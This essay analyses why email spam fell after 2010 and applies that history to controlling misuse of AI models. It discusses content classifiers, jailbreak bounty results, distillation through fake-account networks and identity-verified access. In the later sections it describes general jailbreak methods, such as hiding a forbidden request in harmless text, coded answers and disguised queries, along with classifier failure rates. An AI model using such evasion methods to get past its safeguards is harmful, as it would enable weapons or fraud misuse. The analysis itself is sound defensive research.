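SpamIt's closure on 27 September 2010 reduced spam by an estimated 50 billion messages a day, according to CircleID's *Global Spam Levels Drop Following Certain Events* (2010), or about a fifth of the 260 billion a day by which Cisco's count fell in a year. With the 30 billion a day estimated for Rustock, the combined reduction is still less than a third of the fall, and the two estimates partly overlap because SpamIt paid Rustock's operators. The sum is rough because the companies that made these estimates disagreed about the total, but it suggests that the two best-known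 events do not explain the whole decline.

Authorities and researchers also acted against the Bredolab and Mega-D botnets that autumn and winter. Grooten saw a strong correlation between takedowns and drops in spam, and thought sender authentication had little to do with the decline. Krebs on Security, which published the graph Grooten relied on, cautioned that it showed correlation, not direct causation. The case for takedowns is still fairly strong, because several drops came within days or weeks of a botnet losing its servers or its source of income.

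It is harder to explain why other spammers did not quickly fill the gap. Bagle seemed to be doing so in March 2011, but Martin reports that its output had fallen by 80% by July. Poor returns may be part of the reason. Rao and Reiley estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. At 225 billion messages a day, the volume during a peak in July 2010, that is about $2.40 per million messages. With a 40% commission, the spammer would get about $1, roughly the lowest estimate of what it cost to send a million messages through Cutwail. The average return over a whole year was probably higher, but many spammers would still have had little reason to pay for a new botnet.

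Filters probably contributed to these poor returns. They improve gradually, so they are a weak explanation for the sudden drops of 2010, but they may have helped keep the volume down afterwards.

Some spammers also changed their methods. Martin noted a rise in attacks that flood websites with traffic, and Zink thought that spammers had moved to social networks, snowshoe sending and smaller, targeted campaigns. In CircleID's *Spam Is on the Decline; What Are the Implications?* (2011), Zink showed that spam from the large webmail services had risen since March 2010 while total spam fell, partly because he had added more of those services' IP addresses to the count. This mail was harder to filter because blocking the services' addresses would have caused many false positives and content filters took longer to update.

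Cloudmark's figures from early 2013 suggest that controls on accounts affected how much of a provider's outgoing mail was spam. Krebs on Security reports that spam made up 22% of the mail Cloudmark saw from Yahoo users, 11% from Microsoft's and 6% from Google's. One shop sold Yahoo accounts for $35 per thousand and Gmail accounts for $300 per thousand. Andrew Conway, an engineer at Cloudmark, said that Google was much better at preventing bulk sign-ups and that spammers take the easiest route. If so, Google's controls may have moved some spam to Yahoo without reducing the total, though they would still have protected Gmail's reputation as a sender.

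### How much the early checks stopped

When less spam is sent, the amount readers see does not fall by the same proportion. In a 2014 post, Cisco reasoned that if a filter stops 99.9% of spam, doubling the spam sent from 1,000 to 2,000 messages doubles the number that reach the inbox from one to two. This is true only if the extra spam is as easy to catch as the rest, and Grooten pointed out that the spam that had disappeared since 2008 was relatively easy to block.

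Several sources report how much mail a provider stopped before content filtering. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) studies seven weeks of mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Mori and colleagues used mail sent to the University of Wisconsin, and Ouyang and colleagues used mail to the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI). Rao and Reiley give a figure for Yahoo's IP blocklist, and Microsoft's security report gives one for its business filtering service.

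| Source | Mail studied | Stopped before content filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Clayton | British provider, 2008 | 32–56% of spam |
| Mori and colleagues | University of Wisconsin, 2007 | 86% to nearly 90% of spam, at best |
| Ouyang and colleagues | ICSI, May 2009 to August 2010 | 66–88% of spam, by blocklist |
| Rao and Reiley | Yahoo, 2011 | 80% of all mail, by blocklist |
| Microsoft | Business customers, 2010 | 95.3% of all mail |

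The British figure is low partly because only some of the provider's customers had the Policy Blocklist, greylisting or strict tests of SMTP behaviour. The early checks also relied heavily on detectable faults in the botnets' sending, such as addressing mail to recipients who did not exist. The provider refused as many as 900,000 messages a day for this reason before McColo was disconnected, and about 50,000 afterwards. Blocklist refusals also fell by a larger proportion than total spam, and the overall share of spam stopped before the content filter settled at about 43%.

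Microsoft's figure is high partly because its early checks rejected mail to addresses that did not exist. Rejecting that mail saves computing resources, but nobody would have read it anyway. Of every 1,000 messages, the early checks stopped 953, the content filter stopped 21, and 26 reached an inbox. The content filter accounted for only about 2% of the blocked messages, but without it customers would have received 47 messages, at least 21 of them unwanted, instead of 26.

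The Wisconsin figure is an upper limit on the share of spam that lists of senders could block. Mori and colleagues found that 86% of spam came from machines they could identify as home computers or professional spammers' servers, though they also describe the limit as nearly 90%. They built some of their lists from the same month of mail they tested them on, which no real operator can do, and their lists of professional spammers became less effective within days or weeks.

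Blocking all of these machines would also have stopped 8% of the mail that the university's content filter had judged to be wanted. Mori and colleagues found that, on average, 96.5% of the mail from the machines responsible was spam, and suspected that the filter had missed much of the spam in this 8%. If so, sender lists would have corrected some of the filter's mistakes. But the lists also depended on the filter, because many professional spammers used servers that looked legitimate. A receiver would have to judge the content of the first messages from these servers before it had reason to list them.

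### A drop that may be an accounting change

At ICSI, the blocklist's share of the spam was 85% in May 2009 and 68% in August 2010, with large swings in between. It dropped to 47% in September 2010. The share is the number of messages the blocklist refused, divided by that number plus the spam that got through.

Ouyang and colleagues suggested that botnet closures had shifted spam to sources that the blocklists covered less well. Their monthly counts, each based on one week of mail, point to a simpler explanation.

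| Thousands of messages | August 2010 | September 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the blocklist | 102 | 40 |
| Excluded for other reasons | 21 | 81 |
| Both together | 123 | 121 |
| Spam that got through | 48 | 46 |

The "other reasons" include a nonexistent recipient, a malformed greeting, an encrypted connection and an attempt that contained no message. ICSI's server probably began to check recipients or greetings before it consulted the blocklist, so refusals that the blocklist used to make would have been counted under "other reasons". If the blocklist had instead become much worse, more spam should have got through, but slightly less did.

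Ouyang and colleagues found that Germany's share of the spam that passed the blocklist rose from 16% in July to 54% in August and 74% in September. But most of that increase came by August, when the blocklist was still refusing 102,000 messages in a week.

The measured contribution of a defence can depend heavily on the order of the checks. In results for July 2010, a classifier that used only the first packet of each connection could have caught 41.5% of the spam by itself. Placed after a blocklist, it raised the share caught by only 1.9 percentage points, from 80% to 81.9%, because the blocklist had already stopped most of the spam the classifier could recognise.

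### Dividing the credit

Yahoo's figure allows a rough estimate of how much blocklists contributed compared with everything that came after them. If 88 of every 100 incoming messages are spam, and the 80 that the blocklists refuse are all spam, then the blocklists reduce the spam from 88 messages to 8, an elevenfold cut.

The remaining reduction depends on how much spam reaches inboxes. The table uses a range of 1.8% to 3%, and Rao and Reiley's figure of a 300-fold overall reduction. The last row assumes that, without blocklists, the later layers would stop the same proportion of all spam as they now stop of the 8 messages that reach them.

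| For every 88 spam messages sent | 3% reach inboxes | 1.8% reach inboxes | 1 in 300 reaches an inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number that reach inboxes | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Cut by blocklists | 11 times | 11 times | 11 times |
| Further cut by later layers | 3 times | 5 times | 27 times |
| Number in inboxes with blocklists alone | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Number in inboxes with later layers alone | 29 | 17 | 3 |

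Blocklists accounted for between 91% and 94% of the messages stopped, depending on the column. With blocklists alone, an inbox would still contain 8 spam messages for every 12 wanted ones, making it 40% spam. Adding the later layers would reduce that share to between 2% and 18%.

Credit can be divided by counting how many times each defence halves the spam, which avoids favouring whichever comes first. The blocklists' elevenfold cut is about 3.5 halvings. If the later layers cut the remaining spam by a factor of three to five, or about 1.6 to 2.3 halvings, blocklists get 60–68% of the credit. If the later layers cut it by a factor of 27, or 4.8 halvings, the blocklists' share falls to 42% and the later layers get most of the credit.

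The figures are not reliable enough to show which of these results is right. They come from different sources and years, and Yahoo's mix of mail may have differed from the world's. Symantec put spam at 72.9% of email in mid-2011. If that had been true of Yahoo's mail, a blocklist that refused 80% of messages would have refused some wanted ones. The result also depends heavily on the share of spam assumed. The blocklists cut spam 17-fold if 85 of the 100 messages are spam, but less than eightfold if 92 are.

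The later layers use domain scores, authentication, link scores and user reports, as well as text classifiers, to decide where an accepted message goes. The calculation measures only their combined contribution, so it cannot show how much came from analysing the wording.

### Overlap and the missing experiment

The effect of blocklists is hard to separate from that of later layers, because a provider can use its verdicts on messages to decide which machines to list. According to Microsoft, its filtering service automatically blocklisted IP addresses that sent a lot of illegitimate mail. Suppose a content filter blocks the first 50 spam messages from a new machine, and the blocklist then blocks the next 10,000. In the server's log, the blocklist accounts for 99.5% of the blocked messages, although without the filter the machine might have stayed unlisted until users complained.

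No large provider appears to have published a test that switches off one defence for a random group of users. Such a test would expose those users to fraud. It is safer to run the other filters on mail that the blocklist would have refused, but the server has to accept that mail first. ICSI's researchers had recorded the packets of refused mail, so they could test their first-packet classifier on it, but they could not test a content filter because the server had never received the text.

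A short experiment would also probably understate a defence's long-term value, because it would not show how spammers adapt when the defence is permanently removed. If a provider abandoned blocklists, spammers could keep using the same servers and spend the savings on disguising their messages. If it abandoned content filters, they could stop disguising their text and spend more on clean addresses and accounts.

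The closest available comparison is between two very different tests. Google's text model caught about 99% of spam by itself in 2023, while the Wisconsin ceiling for sender lists in 2007 was 86–90%. But Google did not describe its test mail, and its model benefited from sixteen more years of progress in machine learning. Google's result suggests that text classifiers can do most of the filtering. It doesn't show that they could have done so at the height of botnet spam, when a provider that gave up a blocklist like Yahoo's would have had to receive and analyse five times as much mail.

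## What the email precedent implies for controlling misuse of AI

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can judge each request and answer, or it can judge the user who sends the requests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, do both and publish reports on the misuse they catch. Their documents are detailed enough to check how far the experience with spam applies to AI.

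### Classifiers on prompts and answers

Anthropic's best-documented classifiers are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version. Its developers trained it on artificial examples of harmful and acceptable content, which they generated from a "constitution" that lists the kinds of content in each category. When a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new examples. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer while the model is still writing it.

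People try to defeat such classifiers with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text, or make the model answer in coded language that seemed innocent when a classifier checked the answer without the prompt. The new design uses a classifier that checks the prompt and answer together.

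Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so Cunningham and colleagues screen exchanges first with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers Claude already computes while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system adds only 3.5% as much computation as the first design did. A mail server saves work in a similar way when it consults a blocklist before running a content filter. But the probe is a content check, and the provider has to process a prompt anyway to answer it. Saving computation is therefore a weaker reason to judge the sender first than it is in email.

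Anthropic tested each design by offering bounties to people who could find a single strategy that made Claude answer eight weapons-related questions in detail. Cunningham and colleagues recorded a serious failure when a strategy got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| Design | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
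|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

The last row looks best, but its rate is based on a single failure. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Some experts outside the programme were also stronger attackers than the bounty hunters. With automated tools and a lot of effort, they found jailbreaks for the third design that worked on most of the questions they tried.

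Sharma and colleagues reported that the original classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic. The drop to 0.05% overstates the new design's improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' version of the old design refused only 0.073%. At 0.05%, the system refuses 5,000 of every 10 million requests. Very few users want help with a weapon, so nearly all of those refusals are probably false positives. Spam filtering is easier because nearly half of the mail being filtered is spam.

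### Bans and networks of fake accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some of the most notable operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Bans often worked only briefly. In May, a classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Investigators traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days and was soon using consumer subscriptions under new identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly reports that an influence operation, probably from Russia, returned.

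The largest networks of fake accounts were used to copy Claude through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This is a normal technique when the other model's owner agrees. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Many such accounts belong to proxy services, which resell access and replace accounts as Anthropic bans them. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

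In September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. When the company banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba shifted its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic's figures for three of the campaigns show how differently they spread their requests:

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
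| Xiaomi, over 20 days | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |

If each account sent an equal share of the requests, a limit of 100 requests a day would have stopped most of Alibaba's traffic and none of Moonshot's. Moonshot's pattern resembles snowshoe sending, and an ordinary user might easily send six requests a day. Anthropic could find such accounts only by connecting them through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other records, much as webmail companies find groups of fake voters.

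Account bans do not seem to have solved the problem. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collected by around 90–99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), these methods restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the working it produces before an answer. Yang's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施* (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, reported that Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. But earlier bans had not prevented very large distillation campaigns, so most of the reduction probably came from limiting what users could extract.

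Anthropic calls this early evidence, and its count leaves out any distillation it fails to detect. The new classifiers have a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but customers can be charged for legitimate requests that the classifiers block. Even so, a control on content seems to have worked better here than controls on accounts, although experience with email would suggest concentrating on accounts when high-volume abuse comes through fake ones.

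### Identity checks and verified access

Banks must verify their customers' identities before doing business with them, a practice called know-your-customer (KYC). The equivalent proposal for AI is that a provider should verify users before giving them its most capable models or relaxing its safeguards.

OpenAI introduced a check of this kind in April 2025 for organisations that wanted to build software on its latest models. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that it would require a government photo ID and tie each developer to one organisation. An analyst pointed out to IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI was verifying the organisation, not each of its users. A verified company that passes on requests from thousands of strangers poses the same problem as a mail server with many customers.

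Anthropic now asks some users for identification too. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says individuals need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations must also give a business registration number. The company can require this when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Google uses phone verification in much the same way.

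Other programmes give verified users more access than the public gets. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It serves people who look for security flaws in order to fix them, whose requests can look just like an attacker's. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and know-your-customer checks.

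The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting OpenAI Daybreak* explains that individual members also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy. Approved users of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, get fewer refusals from some models, and the higher tier, Daybreak Red, covers more powerful ones. Organisations that want the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber need separate approval and must connect from an approved IP address. Some safeguards stay on for all users.

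OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to describe themselves and their intended use. According to *Request access*, OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind, its most capable life sciences model, to eligible institutions. The company concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

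These programmes use account controls to reduce false positives from content controls. Gmail did something similar in 2006 by letting mail from domains with high reputation scores skip the statistical filter.

A personhood credential, like Friedman and Resnick's once-only pseudonym, would show only that an account belongs to a real person who has no other such credential. If every Claude account required one, a proxy service with 20,000 accounts would have to find 20,000 people willing to lend or sell theirs. But the credential would not show whether its holder works in a supervised laboratory, and it would not stop a dangerous person who needs only one account.

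### The case for following email

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a model usually can't distinguish harmful from harmless use because it lacks the context. For example, "phishing emails are just regular emails", because the harm is in the linked page or the attachment, which the model never receives. A model that refused to write any email that could be used for phishing would have to refuse to write emails at all.

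Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Against phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of bad web addresses. This mainly supports defences at the receiving end rather than controls on AI accounts, and an email scanner may itself be a content classifier. But they also see an advantage in monitoring accounts. An investigator can review hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps the resulting attack, whereas a classifier must judge each request as it arrives. They add that the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some people.

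Anthropic's September report gives a good example of misuse that no single exchange reveals. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.4 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no conversation on its own showed how the studio made money or whom it deceived. The number of personas and messages was much stronger evidence of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia.

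Attackers can also vary their wording easily. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), which looks for lessons in cybersecurity, notes that even bloggers can keep jailbreaks working against current models, while defences take substantial effort and generalise poorly to other attacks. One company that wanted Claude's reasoning sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A content classifier has to withstand every technique in such a test, whereas an investigator who sees all the requests together can recognise that someone is testing the system.

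The argument that providers can make accounts expensive is weaker. The University of Cambridge researchers found that a fake phone verification costs about $0.26 in the United States. At that price, the phone checks for 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,200, which is trivial for a company that trains large AI models. Each account would have to cost about $42 to add $1 million to the cost of the campaign. Photo ID and a live selfie must be harder to fake than a phone number, and black-market prices would show by how much, as they did for Google's sign-up checks.

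*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that there is no general rule about where defences belong and that some belong in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

Anthropic's later experience with biology supports half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They wrote that most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary biology, so a model could avoid helping only by refusing the whole subject. Anthropic found that its classifiers did little to impede two projects on toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons, and it concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users. But Narayanan and Kapoor also played down the danger because the information was already on the internet.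 Anthropic's current models can help with complex research tasks, and the company says it can no longer be sure that this help is too limited to be dangerous.

### When one success is enough

Spam filters are useful even when a small percentage of spam gets through, because each message earns so little. But even one complete answer from an AI model on how to make a weapon that could kill thousands of people may be unacceptable.

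Suppose each attempt to get past a classifier has an independent 1 in 198,000 chance of success. An attacker who can make 100 attempts before losing an account has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting through. With 1,000 such accounts, the chance rises to about 40%. Account controls limit how many attempts the attacker gets, and the classifier determines the odds of each one. Without a classifier, the first attempt would succeed, however much the account cost.

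The real odds could be much worse, because attackers learn from each refusal and share what works. Someone who starts with another person's jailbreak may need only one attempt.

Disguising a request also has a drawback that disguising spam does not. A reader can understand "ref1nance" as easily as "refinance", but a model that has to decode a disguised question and encode its answer tends to reason less well. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, it answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, and 49% and 32.3% under two kinds of disguise. They warn that attackers may find disguises that impair the model less.

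An attacker who wants dangerous information from an AI can reword the question, but the answer must still contain that information. Classifiers can therefore target it, just as spam filters could target the link to the seller's shop. In this case the email precedent supports content classifiers, although people often cite it against them. For phishing, it supports other controls, because the attacker can change any of the email's wording.

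### Who reports the mistakes

Spam recipients complain about the spam a filter misses but rarely notice the legitimate email it removes. AI providers get the opposite feedback, because a user who gets help with a crime has no reason to report it, while a user who is wrongly refused notices at once. OpenAI, for example, invites members of Daybreak to contact its support staff if a model blocks clearly defensive work. AI providers therefore hear much more about wrongful refusals than about the abuse they miss, and customers' complaints push them to relax their safeguards.

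Victims could report harm, but they seldom know which company's model an attacker used, so a provider has to find other evidence, such as alerts from its own classifiers, tips from other companies or a visible attack. The investigation of the virus research began with a classifier's alert and ended with account bans. Gmail similarly used its filters' results to score senders, but its users could correct the filters both when they missed spam and when they marked legitimate mail as spam. An AI provider gets no such correction when its classifier misses misuse.

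Alerts about an account can also come from honest use, so they need careful interpretation. If a classifier refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests at random, a user who sends 1,000 requests will get at most one refusal about nine times in ten. Twenty refusals would be extremely unlikely by chance, but a virologist might get that many for honest work because their questions are similar and all concern the forbidden subject. Newsletters had a similar problem with spam reports. Verified access is one remedy.

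### What one provider can see

An AI provider has some advantages that mail companies never had. It can require an account or a key for every request, whereas a mail company had to deal with strangers' servers that could send messages under a false name. The provider sees both the question and the answer and can change what it returns, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Claude's reasoning. It can also withdraw a user's access across its whole service without persuading thousands of independent operators to consult a blocklist.

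The provider loses these advantages when users reach its model through other companies. One relay account in Anthropic's report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, so a single score for the account would not have described any of them well. Some customers also have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. This protects confidential work but hides patterns across requests. The users of the banned biology platform continued to reach Claude through partners that had this arrangement.

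A single provider also can't see what happens on its competitors' services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. The biology platform automatically sent a more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Zhipu, another Chinese company that Anthropic accuses of distillation, gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cyber abilities. It switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Spammers similarly moved from Gmail accounts to Yahoo accounts.

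Blocklists partly solved this problem in email by letting operators share what they knew. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing is most useful when an abuser uses the same IP addresses, payment cards or software at several companies. Like the address lists that Google's services could share, these reports are safer to use as evidence than as grounds for an automatic ban.

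None of these controls can be enforced on models that people download. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that define a trained model, and anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. The developer has no account to suspend, and the user can remove any classifier. One Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report already ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. A spammer with a private mail server still has to deliver to someone else's server, which can refuse the message, whereas someone running a private model can get an answer without anyone else's permission.

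The remaining defences operate where the output causes harm. A mail provider can filter a phishing email whether a person, Claude or a downloaded model wrote it. For weapons, the equivalent would be controls on materials and laboratories, which AI companies can't impose and the email precedent doesn't cover.

### Stolen accounts and the cost of identification

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but not who is using it. In one case, criminals stole a company's API key, a string of characters that lets software use a model at the owner's expense, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The requests appeared to Claude's provider to come from a legitimate customer, just as spam from a compromised account appears to come from the account's real user.

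OpenAI's physical security keys make it much harder to take over a verified person's account with a stolen password. They don't protect a copied API key, but GPT-6 Cyber's list of approved IP addresses does, unless the thief can also use the owner's network. Neither measure stops a verified user from selling access.

A provider that requires identification from everyone also burdens all its honest users. When Anthropic introduced ID checks, TechRadar reported that some users worried about how the company would store and use their data. Anthropic says that its verification partner, Persona, holds the images, and that Anthropic itself looks at them only when necessary and doesn't use them to train models. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that the checks will deter some hackers and make users' activity easier to trace, but will also drive some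 customers away and create disputes about appeals.

Some people can't get access, however honest they are. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI does not approve anyone under 18. The company also had to withdraw access from some verified users after a technical fault in its verification process, and told them that reapplying did not guarantee approval. Email's newcomers could usually earn a better reputation by sending wanted mail for a few weeks, but a security researcher in an excluded country has no comparable way to earn access.

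### Which control suits which misuse

The email precedent is most useful when applied to different kinds of misuse separately. The table sorts them by how many requests they need and how much harm one success can do.

| Misuse | Requests needed | Harm from one success | Controls that fit best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scams, fake personas | Very many | Usually limited to one victim | Detection across accounts, sending limits |
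| Distillation | Very many | Very small | Detection across accounts, restrictions on what answers reveal |
| Targeted fraud | Few | Sometimes a large financial loss | Mail filters and payment checks |
| Breaking into computer networks | Often many | Large | Classifiers, account monitoring, verified access for defenders |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Possibly few | Catastrophic | Classifiers for everyone, verified access for researchers |

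The email precedent supports account controls most clearly for scams that depend on volume, such as romance scams. The operator needs many conversations to make money, which gives the provider time to find a pattern and makes each lost account expensive. Text classifiers have little to detect when every message reads like ordinary flirtation. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, also needs volume, but the companies behind it can afford to keep replacing accounts for far longer than a pharmacy spammer could.

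Targeted fraud was the hardest case for mail filters, and an AI provider is no better placed to catch it, because the criminal may need only one unremarkable email from the model. A bank that checks a changed account number, or an employee who calls the supplier, has information that the model and the mail filter lack.

Computer intrusions fall between bulk abuse and the gravest misuse. They often take many requests, so monitoring accounts can reveal them, but the provider may have little time to act. In one case, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft in hours. A classifier can interrupt an intrusion at the first clearly harmful step, while an investigator may find the account only after the data is gone. Defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, so a strict classifier would also hinder their work repairing flaws unless they had verified access.

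The email precedent gives little support for relying mainly on account controls to keep AI from being misused for weapons of mass destruction. A high price or the threat of a ban discourages someone who needs repeated access, but not someone who needs only one answer. The content check therefore has to apply to every user by default, with exceptions for verified researchers whose work the classifier would otherwise block. Those exceptions should be narrow. Fraudulent invoices reached inboxes because of GitHub's good reputation, and a dangerous request from a verified laboratory's account could likewise get through if the provider stopped checking that account's requests.
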